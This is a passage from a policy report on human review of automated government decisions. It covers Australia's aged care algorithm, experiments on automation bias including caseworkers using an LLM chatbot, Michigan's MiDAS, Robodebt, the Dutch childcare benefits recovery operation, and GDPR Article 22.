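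The delegates who made the original decisions could not have chosen a different level, and the Rules bind the department's reviewers too, so the reviewers presumably changed most of these levels by finding that an answer was wrong or out of date. If so, the department is right that poor assessments cause many of the bad results, but review would offer little to people whose assessors recorded everything correctly and whose level is still too low. The published totals do not separate these people from those whose assessments contained wrong or outdated answers.

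Requests have become more common. In *Coalition puts the care back into aged care with bill to restore human override*, Anne Webster, an opposition MP arguing for a change in the law, puts the increase at nearly six-fold in a year. However, a new programme would produce some extra disputes in any case.

### The override bill and the government's alternative

In June 2026 the opposition's health spokesperson, Senator Anne Ruston, introduced a bill to restore assessors' power to override the algorithm, as HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule the algorithm* (2026) reported. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties had signed an open letter asking for human oversight. Also in June, SBS News revealed that the government had quietly begun a rapid review of the algorithm.

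The Senate passed Ruston's bill around the beginning of July, although Labor voted against it. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, then promised that the government would devise its own form of human oversight for disputed results. The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee it. Critics were also dissatisfied, and one called the concession a "damning admission" (SBS News, *'Damning admission'*, 2026). To become law, Ruston's bill would also have to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

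The government put its escalation route into an aged care bill that is mainly about a new commissioner for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. A Senate committee took submissions on the bill in July, including one from National Seniors Australia, a consumer body with nearly 300,000 members. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

The two proposals would give different people the power to change a result. Under Ruston's bill, the assessor who has met the applicant could correct the level before the decision went out, without the applicant having to do anything. Under the government's plan, disputed cases would go to someone else. That would make it easier to keep standards consistent and control spending, the department's main concerns. But it would help only people whose cases someone escalates, and frail people who live alone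 are poorly placed to press for that. Much will also depend on how the department defines "exceptional". If a fault in the algorithm affects thousands of people in the same way, for example by giving too little weight to dementia, none of their cases will count as exceptional.

Nobody yet knows whether it has such a fault. The government has announced an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, due to report in the first half of 2027. A Senate committee has issued only an interim report. The exceptional-circumstances route will therefore probably open before anyone has established how often the ordinary route goes wrong.

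## How often do human reviewers catch a system's mistakes?

Giving Australian aged care delegates the power to override the algorithm would help applicants only if the delegates overrode the results that were incorrect. In 2022 Green tested that assumption more generally by comparing 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight with research on how people use automated advice. Twenty restrict decisions made with no human involvement, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. All of them rely on a person being able to tell a bad result from a good one, but Green concluded that the great majority of studies suggest people can't.

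Some of those studies are about people who trust a machine too much. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges regularly disagree with risk scores, but often to detain people whom the tool would release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The usual remedies include training, which reduces automation bias without removing it, and explanations, which can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's recommendation has worked better.

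Green thinks reviewers miss mistakes partly because of the task itself. Agencies tend to adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then expect the same staff to spot its bad predictions. This explains failures with risk scores better than it explains a case like Maria Lind's, where a caseworker could disprove the €1,900 with a phone call. Much of the research in Green's review is about forecasts, which nobody can check when they are made.

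### Caseworkers with a chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles on California's food benefits. These caseworkers help people apply but do not decide claims. The researchers modelled the 45 multiple-choice questions on errors that auditors find in real cases, and had experts verify the answers.

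A control group of 31 participants answered the questions without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a suggestion from a large language model chatbot beside each question. The researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance to set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels from 53% to 100%, so the results don't depend on how accurate chatbots were in 2025.

On average the suggestions helped a lot. Caseworkers scored 49% alone and 70% with a chatbot. To see what happened when the chatbot was wrong, the researchers looked at 35 questions for which some participants had received a wrong suggestion:

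| Questions | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

The fall from 75% to 30% on the easy questions is the most alarming result, since most caseworkers would have answered them correctly without the chatbot. But only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

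The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they reported following about 70% of its suggestions whether it was mediocre or perfect. More experienced caseworkers did only slightly better.

Gosciak and colleagues mainly compare caseworkers who have a chatbot with caseworkers who don't. A government that adds a person to check a machine needs to compare the pair with the machine alone, and the caseworkers did badly on that comparison. On the 35 questions, they turned 27% of the chatbot's correct suggestions into wrong answers and only about 19% of its wrong suggestions into right ones. By the error formula given earlier, reviewers with those rates would improve on a chatbot only if it was wrong more than about 59% of the time.

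This was a harsh test, though, because the researchers asked participants not to use search engines or other tools. Participants had to check the chatbot against their own memory, while at work they could open the policy manual. They also said that only about half the questions resembled situations they met in their daily work. The experiment is good evidence about reviewers who have nothing to check a result against, as is the case for many officials in this report, but weaker evidence about reviewers who have something to consult.

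### Harsh grades and familiar stereotypes

In a Greek experiment, Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos gave more than 1,300 teachers a piece of student work in their own subject and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The teachers could check the grade against a checklist showing which parts of the work were correct. The grade was always wrong, because the work deserved either an 8 or a 2. Some teachers believed an AI system had given the 5, and others believed a colleague had.

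In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Dolan (2026) found that when a suggested grade of 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from AI gave final grades 22% further from the correct grade than teachers who thought it came from a colleague. When the 5 was too generous, where teachers thought it came from made no statistically significant difference. The 22% is relative, so if teachers left one point of a colleague's error uncorrected, they would leave about 1.2 points of an AI's.

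These teachers rated AI less fair and less competent than a colleague, and most did not want to use it. Polish job centre staff also went along with a computer they distrusted, but they had to justify every change in writing. The teachers only had to enter a different number, so working conditions can't fully explain deference. Dolan reports that teachers seemed to take strictness as a sign of competence. If caseworkers do the same, they will be least likely to question wrongful refusals and debts, but nobody has shown that the finding applies to benefits as well as school grades.

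The direction of the advice also mattered in three Dutch experiments published in 2023 by the public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc. They distinguish automation bias from selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert.

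In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's. The second, with 904 people, had the same result, but the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants more readily followed a prediction of poor performance, from either the algorithm or the expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

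The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants might also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways, or guessed what the researchers were looking for.

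In this design, people show no automation bias if they accept bad advice from machines as often as they accept it from experts, so they can show no bias and still fail to catch the errors.

An overall catch rate can also conceal selective adherence. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 100 people from a minority and 100 other people, and its reviewers correct 20 of the minority's refusals and 50 of the others. The office could truthfully report that its reviewers catch 35% of mistakes, even though they catch mistakes against the minority less than half as often as those against everyone else.

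### Can overseers stop a discriminatory system?

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested this directly in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers against the clock and decided how much borrowed money to pay back. In 2023, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany then chose whom to "hire" or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had actually done.

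About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a model that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants who had a model how it worked, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

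Participants followed both models equally often, so the warning made no visible difference. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

But this slight influence changed who got chosen. Participants deciding alone favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory model it became a preference for men. The discriminatory model also led participants to discriminate against Italians, and the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality. An auditor who saw these professionals reject nearly half of a model's recommendations might have praised their independence, even though the model's bias was affecting their choices.

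Gaudeul and colleagues found that personal preferences influenced participants who had the fair model as much as those who had no model. The fair model therefore neither removed the influence of those preferences nor strengthened it. The researchers conclude that participants overrode the fair model to favour the kinds of applicants they already preferred, but these results support a milder reading.

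In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. According to the Commission's summary in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion for hiring and lending decisions with a few euros at stake, but a public official who must give reasons for each decision might behave differently.

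### Child welfare screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence on the other side comes from real cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers at the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016, a machine-learning model has given most calls a score from 1 to 20, using welfare, health and criminal justice records. The highest scores also trigger a "mandatory" flag, which means the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

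For a time, the software wrongly read some of those records as zeros, so some workers saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared both the correct scores and the ones shown with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the county introduced the model.

The workers did use the tool. Among families whose true score was high enough for the flag, they had investigated 58% before it arrived and investigated 71% afterwards. But they did not follow it blindly:

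- They investigated 66% of all the calls that carried the flag, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.
- Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% if the score was too low, and around 30% of the others.
- When a family should have had the flag, they investigated about as often even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

The workers were therefore much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. More than half of the mistaken flags still led to an investigation, though some of those families may have needed one for reasons outside the score.

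Their suspicions seem to have been sound. In the 11-to-15 range, social workers who visited the families offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low and to 15% of the others. This is some evidence of real need, although it relies on the visiting social workers' judgement.

In this study, a displayed score was "wrong" if it differed from the one the model would have given with correct data. The study shows that experienced staff can often avoid being misled by bad data, as Lind's caseworker could with an up-to-date payslip, but not that they could spot a bad prediction from a model with perfect data, which is the task Green considers so hard.

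De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the office helped workers catch mistakes. The workers knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They had learned to screen calls before the model existed. They were also free to disagree with the score, although they needed a supervisor's consent to override the highest ones. The screen showed no explanation of the score. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

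| Reviewers | Facts for checking the result | What it took to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles caseworkers | Only what they remembered | Choosing another answer |
| Greek teachers | A checklist of correct and incorrect parts | Entering another grade |
| Recruitment and banking professionals | The same few characteristics that the models drew on | Choosing the other applicant, usually for less pay |
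| Allegheny call workers | The call and the county's own records | A supervisor's consent, for the highest scores only |

Access to independent facts looks like the most important difference, but the Greek teachers had that too and still deferred to harsh grades. The call workers may have been more careful because they had experience with real cases and knew that a child might be in danger. The study used data from past events, not a planned experiment, so it cannot separate these causes. It also doesn't show whether new staff, who have never screened calls without a score, would do as well.

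### What Michigan's investigators added

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided some of the state unemployment agency's fraud cases alone, while an investigator also handled others. MiDAS made fraud findings on its own from October 2013 to August 2015.

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that it was wrong 93% of the time, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. That figure comes from a partial review, in which the state had checked 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). It does not come from the state audit of the software, Michigan Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016), whose figure was about appeals. Judges upheld only 8% of the agency's findings of misrepresentation and reversed,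 dismissed, modified or sent back the rest, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

The agency finished its review in August 2017 and published the totals in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They cover people who received a fraud penalty and did not appeal:

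| Who made the finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether the agency overturned 43,928 findings, or 70%, by a count that SBAM, a small-business association, published.

The investigators may have halved the error rate. In the cases with staff involvement, the agency had also contacted the claimant, according to its announcement *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), and a claimant can often clear up a discrepancy that the computer can't. But the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

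The table also leaves out every case in which an investigator cleared the claimant, because the agency reviewed only cases that had ended in a penalty. If 85 of every 100 cases sent to investigators were false accusations, they would have had to clear about 73 of those 85 people, and no one guilty, for 44% of the remaining findings to be wrong. If only 44 of every 100 were false, investigators who approved everything would have produced the same 44%. Both scenarios fit the published figures, and only the number of cleared cases could show which is closer to the truth.

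Even the sizes of the two groups are uncertain. In May 2017 the agency counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement and a little over 20,000 decided by computer alone. By August the counts were 22,589 and 40,195, and the August announcement does not explain the change.

A reversal did not necessarily mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. In others, it could no longer support the accusation. The 85% is therefore best read as the share of fraud findings that were not upheld.

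The investigators missed a great deal, and the agency's interim figures help explain why. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement, 6,872 of which the agency had reversed. In 72% of the reversals, or about 4,900 cases, the original finding rested on spreading someone's wages evenly over a quarter of a year, the same mistake as in Robodebt, which averaged yearly income. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method, but it was agency practice at the time, so an investigator could apply it carefully to every file and still falsely accuse thousands of people.

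### Reading an override rate

Agencies rarely publish the kind of evidence that these studies collected. They are more likely to know how often their staff override the system, and a low rate is easy to misread. Imagine three offices that each handle 1,000 cases and override 20 results, all of them correctly:

| Office | Results that would have been wrong | Put right by changing the inputs | Put right by override | Errors left |
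|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful staff | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Poor system, passive staff | 200 | 0 | 20 | 180 |
| Poor system, staff who edit the inputs | 200 | 180 | 20 | 0 |

All three report an override rate of 2%. The Polish rate of under 4% could have come from any of them, or from a mixture.

A high override rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching mistakes either. American judges and the professionals in the Commission's experiment often disagreed with their tools, but this did not improve the results. Green criticises guidance from European regulators that treats frequent agreement as a sign of automated decision-making, because it encourages people to disagree more without making them better at judging when to do so. He argues that if an agency needs many overrides before it can trust a system, it should repair the system or stop using it.

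To find the office with 180 errors, someone has to look at the results that staff approved. Independent reviewers can take a random sample of approved cases and decide them again from the full file, without seeing the original result. The sample need not be enormous. If 1% of approvals were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 of them would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If second reviewers check a sample of 300 approvals and find no mistakes, that is fairly strong evidence that fewer than 1% of approvals are wrong, as long as the reviewers are good at finding mistakes and do not apply the same faulty rule as the system. In Michigan, reviewers who accepted wage averaging would have approved thousands of false findings.

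An agency can also put invented files with known errors into the queue and count how many its staff correct. It needs to include files without errors as well, to measure how often staff change a correct result to a wrong one. The Los Angeles experiment used a similar method, and Allegheny's software fault had a similar effect by accident. Staff who know about the test may be more careful than usual, so the agency would have to make the files look ordinary and spread them over months.

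Neither method reveals when staff edit the inputs, because the final results may still be right. To detect these edits, the software has to record each answer as staff first entered it, every later change, and whether the change came before or after the result appeared. The agency could then run the original answers through the system again and count how many results the edits had altered. A burst of changes just after an unwelcome result would strongly suggest that staff were steering the outcome, though some changes would be honest corrections. These records would not reveal a caseworker who chose a convenient answer the first time, but comparing a sample of recorded answers with the claimants' own accounts would catch some of those cases.

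Time records are weaker evidence of whether reviewers check decisions. A caseworker who approves a refusal in ten seconds has not read a three-page letter, but a longer review time does not prove that the caseworker checked anything. The caseworkers in Los Angeles spent 37 seconds on a typical question with a chatbot and 38 seconds without one, and still let most of the chatbot's mistakes through.

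## What harm follows for the people affected, and how much of it can be undone?

When a reviewer misses a mistake, someone ends up with a debt or loses a benefit, and the harm usually grows until somebody corrects the mistake. If that happens within a week, the person may only have to make one phone call. After five years, landlords, creditors and other offices have also acted on the mistake, and the authority can't undo their actions by correcting its own records.

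### How one wrong decision spreads

Most decisions take effect before anyone reconsiders them. Maria Lind goes without €300 a month from the day the office refuses her claim, so if a review takes six months, she has to find €1,800 elsewhere in the meantime.

A demand for repayment can be worse, because the person has usually spent the money. Suppose the Dutch tax authority reclaims €12,000 in childcare benefit over 24 months, its standard repayment period, at €500 a month. A family with €150 left each month after rent and food falls €350 further behind each month. After two years it owes €8,400 to its landlord, energy company and relatives, before interest or collection fees. If the authority later refunds the €12,000, the family can pay off those debts, but the landlord may already have evicted them.

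Other payments may stop as well. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled in the case of a mother from whom the authority had reclaimed large sums over eight years, partly by deducting money from her rent, healthcare and child benefits. The court found that this had a snowball effect and left the family in serious financial need, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*.

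To stop these harms, the person affected often has to prove a negative. Tom Reid, the warehouse worker with the false Robodebt debt, would have to show that nobody paid him for half a year, and he would have no payslips for the fortnights when he wasn't paid. Proving a negative is even harder for someone who doesn't know what they are accused of.

Some Dutch parents still believe the authority wrongly labelled them as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which could block an affordable repayment plan or a debt settlement. They can claim compensation for the label, but only the authority can search its systems for it. One woman's claim failed because officials said they had found no trace of the label, and she couldn't check. After officials demonstrated their searches in court, the Council of State issued an interim ruling, described in *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven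 over bestaan 'Opzet/Grove Schuld'-kwalificatie* (Raad van State, 2026). It gives the benefits agency ten weeks to investigate and decide her claim again before the final ruling. If officials find nothing about a repayment plan or debt settlement in such cases, they must now explain which systems they searched and how, and respond to the parent's evidence.

### Cancelling Robodebt

An authority can reverse a decision by cancelling it and returning the money, but putting the person back where they would have been without the decision takes much longer and is sometimes impossible.

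Australia refunded people fairly quickly. The government had records of what it had collected, so from July 2020 it could repay most of them without asking them to apply. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first settlement in a class action in June 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected A$751 million of that.

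Compensation took until 2026. Lawyers successfully challenged the first settlement, which had been reached without evidence that the Royal Commission later uncovered. The government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025, and the Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026, as SBS News reported in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

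| Part of the total | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refunds of money the government had collected | A$751 million |
| Debts it cancelled before collecting them | about A$1,012 million |
| First settlement | A$112 million |
| Second settlement, including costs | A$548.5 million |

These amounts total about A$2.42 billion, consistent with SBS News's figure of more than A$2.4 billion for the cost to the government. But over A$1 billion of that is money the government never received and had no right to, and at most about a quarter of the total compensates people for the harm the debts caused.

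The second settlement includes A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. That may be generous for someone who repaid a small debt and soon got the money back, but not for someone who went hungry to pay. The judge thanked two claimants in particular, Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, whose sons died by suicide after the agency pursued them for debts.

Compensation can also reduce people's benefits if the benefits agency counts it as income. Parliament had to pass a law to prevent this for robodebt victims. *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* (AAP News) reported that the payments would be exempt from tax and income tests, and OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate on 17 September. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported that the company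 that funded the lawsuit was meanwhile appealing over its share.

### The Dutch recovery operation

The Dutch government could not simply refund everyone because its records did not show which decisions had been unjust, so it set up a recovery operation to examine each parent's history. Parents qualify if officials treated them with bias, if the strict rules caused them disproportionate hardship, or if they were wrongly labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence. Being selected by the risk model does not by itself qualify a parent.

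Staff first made a quick check, which could lead to a payment of €30,000. They then carried out a full assessment, in which a personal caseworker went through each year's records, listened to the parent's account and, if the parent qualified, apologised for the government. *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026) shows how slowly this went at first:

| Date | Parents who had applied | Full assessments finished or waived | Parents still waiting |
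|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 31,325 | 1,607 | 29,718 |
| December 2021 | 49,491 | 5,333 | 44,158 |
| December 2022 | 59,417 | 20,435 | 38,982 |
| December 2023 | 68,376 | 34,911 | 33,465 |
| December 2024 | 69,251 | 57,479 | 11,772 |
| December 2025 | 69,577 | 69,218 | 359 |

By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, or 63% of applicants.

For financial harm, parents receive an extra 25% of the amount they lost. For distress, they receive €500 for every half-year from the first bad news to the assessment decision, or €10,000 for ten years. The minimum total is €30,000, and about 60% of recognised parents received no more than that. For most of them, a longer wait for the assessment probably didn't increase the payment.

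Many parents went to court over delays. In *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the government told parliament that judges had set it 17,937 deadlines and that it had missed 14,083 (79%). The ministry has paid parents over €59 million in penalties for late decisions. In June 2026 the Council of State found that the benefits agency had become gridlocked, but two district courts were still imposing penalties in August, according to *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (Nieuws.nl, 2026).

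The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. Parents had received over €1.7 billion in compensation from the checks and assessments, an average of about €40,400 each. Public bodies had cancelled about €1.06 billion of families' debts, and the government had paid off €216 million in arrears to private creditors. The government did not take over loans from friends and relatives, because it was often hard to separate overdue payments from the rest of the loan. Parents have to seek compensation for the losses behind those loans instead.

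### Losses that need their own claim

The standard amounts do not cover everything some families lost, such as a home or a job. Parents can claim further damages through the Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, a foundation that works out the damage from the parent's story, or through MijnHerstel, a government website where parents list their losses themselves.

Of the 1,411 agreements the foundation had completed after its pilot phase, 926 were for more than €60,000 on top of the earlier compensation. Parents with serious losses are the most likely to claim, so this doesn't mean that two-thirds of all victims received too little. Some may have received too much. In July 2026 the Ministerie van Financiën answered parliament's questions after press reports of overcompensation. A flat minimum makes some overcompensation unavoidable, but the alternative is to make every parent prove their losses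 before getting anything.

By March 2026 about 19,000 parents had applied for further damages, and about 3,300 had finished. In September the foundation was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675 to have a chance of meeting the government's target of the end of 2027, according to *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (Dagblad010, 2026). At 675 a month it would complete around 10,000 claims by then, but at 300 a month that would take until the summer of 2029. In the parliamentary questions *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, Moinat (2026) cited a newspaper report that parents waited 180 days before the foundation took up their claim. By mid-October the government was expected to miss its target, and a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller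 toeslagenherstel* (Dagblad010, 2026).

Four in five parents still choose the foundation, although they can get an offer through the website within a month. They may expect more money from the foundation, or want a person to hear what happened to them.

Compensation cannot restore people's health or give children back their childhood. Renate Wolbers and Jeroen Wolterink, a couple from Nijverdal, had to repay tens of thousands of euros after the authority wrongly called them fraudsters. A court ruled in 2023 that the state had acted unlawfully. Three years later, they were still seeking full compensation when an independent investigation concluded that the affair had psychologically harmed them and their children, according to *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (Hart van Nederland, 2026).

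In the Hague case, the mother's children sued for their own losses. The state replied that the children had already received the fixed payment for victims' children. The judges held the state liable because it should have considered the children's interests, but stressed that the case was exceptional. They have yet to decide how much the children lost. Other children grew up away from their parents after child protection services removed them. In *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (1848.nl, 2026), a letter to parliament about these young people, the government acknowledged that they had faced one state intervention after another, beginning with the wrongful recoveries.

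Members of parliament also asked how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives. The government replied that it could not give a number.

### Why few complaints do not mean few mistakes

The people these systems harmed most were often the least able to contest the decisions. *Administrative Burden* (2018), by Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, describes the burdens of dealing with the state. Learning costs are the effort of finding out the rules and what the office wants. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, fees and time. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the loss of control over one's own affairs. Lind would have to discover that the office used an old income figure, take time off work to prove it, and deal with people who suspect her of fraud.

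As a rough model, someone will appeal if

*pV* > *L* + *C* + *S*

where *p* is the chance of success as they see it, *V* is what they would gain, and *L*, *C* and *S* are the learning, compliance and psychological costs. If Lind thinks she has a 10% chance of recovering €1,800, an appeal is worth only €180 to her, perhaps less than two days' wages. If the letter had mentioned the €1,900, she would have known that she was almost certain to win. An office that withholds its reasons therefore discourages appeals in two ways, by raising *L* and lowering *p*.

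These burdens fall more heavily on some people than others. Julian Christensen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Human Capital and Administrative Burden* that poverty, illness and ageing can reduce people's ability to concentrate and plan, which they need for paperwork. The economists Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found that when the US government closed local social security offices, the number of people receiving disability benefits in the surrounding areas fell by 16%. The effect was largest among applicants with little education and moderately severe conditions. Their study was about applications, but appeals usually demand more of people.

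People may also stay silent because they know the office is right. The Dutch recovery operation gives a rough idea of how often unchallenged refusals are wrong, because many parents carried on after an initial refusal. Going by the ministry's totals, about 34,500 parents went on to a full assessment without having qualified at the quick check, and roughly 14,740 of them (43%) qualified. Another 5,286 gave up after the quick check, leaving their refusals unchallenged. If their claims had been equally good, about 2,300 of them would have qualified too. The real number is probably lower, since some applicants had no children or had never received the benefit.

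### Which harms could a reviewer have prevented?

Some of this harm came from missing or powerless review, but much of it came from rules that even a well-informed reviewer would have had to apply.

| Harm | Main cause | Could an informed reviewer with power to act have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| A new Dutch applicant waited months while a caseworker searched her file | Selection without a stated reason | Often, by ending the check sooner |
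| The office stopped a benefit without first sending the required reminder | Unlawful working practice | Yes |
| A parent repaid a whole year's benefit because of a small unpaid contribution | The "all or nothing" reading of the law | No, until October 2019 |
| A parent with a fraud label and a debt over €3,000 lost access to an affordable repayment plan | An automatic threshold | Yes, if the reviewer could remove the label |
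| Reid received a false debt of A$5,850 | Averaging, with nobody checking | Yes, if the reviewer could use his actual earnings |
| Recognised victims waited years for compensation | The scale and design of the recovery operation | No |

The "all or nothing" rule probably explains more of the largest Dutch debts than the model does. The benefits agency's own comparison with files selected by a simple rule also supports this.

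The causes of later harms are harder to separate. In 2022 Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar families and found no sign that the affair had, on average, made child protection measures more likely. Many of the affected families already had other problems. The debts could still have been the deciding factor in some families, which an average would not show.

### Who takes the blame?

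*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people can take the blame for failures of automated systems that they barely controlled. Elish compares these people to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By absorbing the blame, they protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height, lost control. Public attention focused much more on their errors than on how automation had left them unprepared.

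Lind's caseworker is in a similar position, because the refusal carries the caseworker's name. A fair test is whether a careful person with the same screen, time and powers would have got the case right. Nobody could have if the screen showed only "€0", but if it showed the dismissal letter and the override worked, the caseworker deserves some of the blame. Australia's aged care assessors fall in between, since they are responsible for the answers they record but not for how the algorithm weights those answers.

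Robodebt mostly operated without a human reviewer who could be blamed, so the burden fell first on the people accused of owing money. Later, in 2024, the Australian Public Service Commissioner found that twelve current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the public service's code of conduct.

Often nobody accepts responsibility. The caseworker can say that the software offered no other figure, and the supplier can say that it connected the register the office had asked for. The office can say that an official approved the refusal, and the tax authority can say that nobody should have used its register for current income. All four may be telling the truth. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

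Lind should not have to work out which of them failed. The benefits office owes her the money, and it chose the supplier and the register and set the caseworker's powers, so it should correct the decision and compensate her first, then recover what it can from the others. But compensation doesn't necessarily make an office more careful. The Dutch government pays for its recovery operation out of general funds, so taxpayers bear the cost of the office's mistakes.

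## When does the law treat a human sign-off as a human decision?

A caseworker's signature can draw blame away from an office. It can also change which rules apply, because several laws give people extra protection only when a decision is fully automated. If an official counts as having made the decision, people lose that protection, so an authority can gain from adding an official who contributes nothing.

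Quick sign-offs also save staff time. An office with 10,000 results a year would need about 28 hours of staff time to approve them at ten seconds each, and about 1,670 hours at ten minutes each. If courts accepted both as human decisions, the office would have a strong financial reason to choose the ten-second version.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The best-known law of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22 can apply to simple formulas as well as machine learning models.

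There are three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. A benefits office will usually need authorisation by law. The authorising law must protect the person's rights, at least by letting them ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

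Oddly, a caseworker's click can leave Maria Lind with less protection than a fully automated refusal. If a statute lets the office refuse her claim automatically, she has a right to ask for a person to look at it. But if a caseworker has already clicked "approve" on the refusal, and the click counts as a human decision, Article 22 does not protect her. She still has her ordinary rights under administrative law, and the office must still keep her data accurate.

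Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, quotes joint guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities. Under the guidelines, an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The guidelines do not bind courts, and they leave open how a court should recognise fabricated involvement.

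### When the score is the decision

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) avoided that problem by looking at an earlier stage. The leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency what data it held, it disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to list the factors or their weights because they were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

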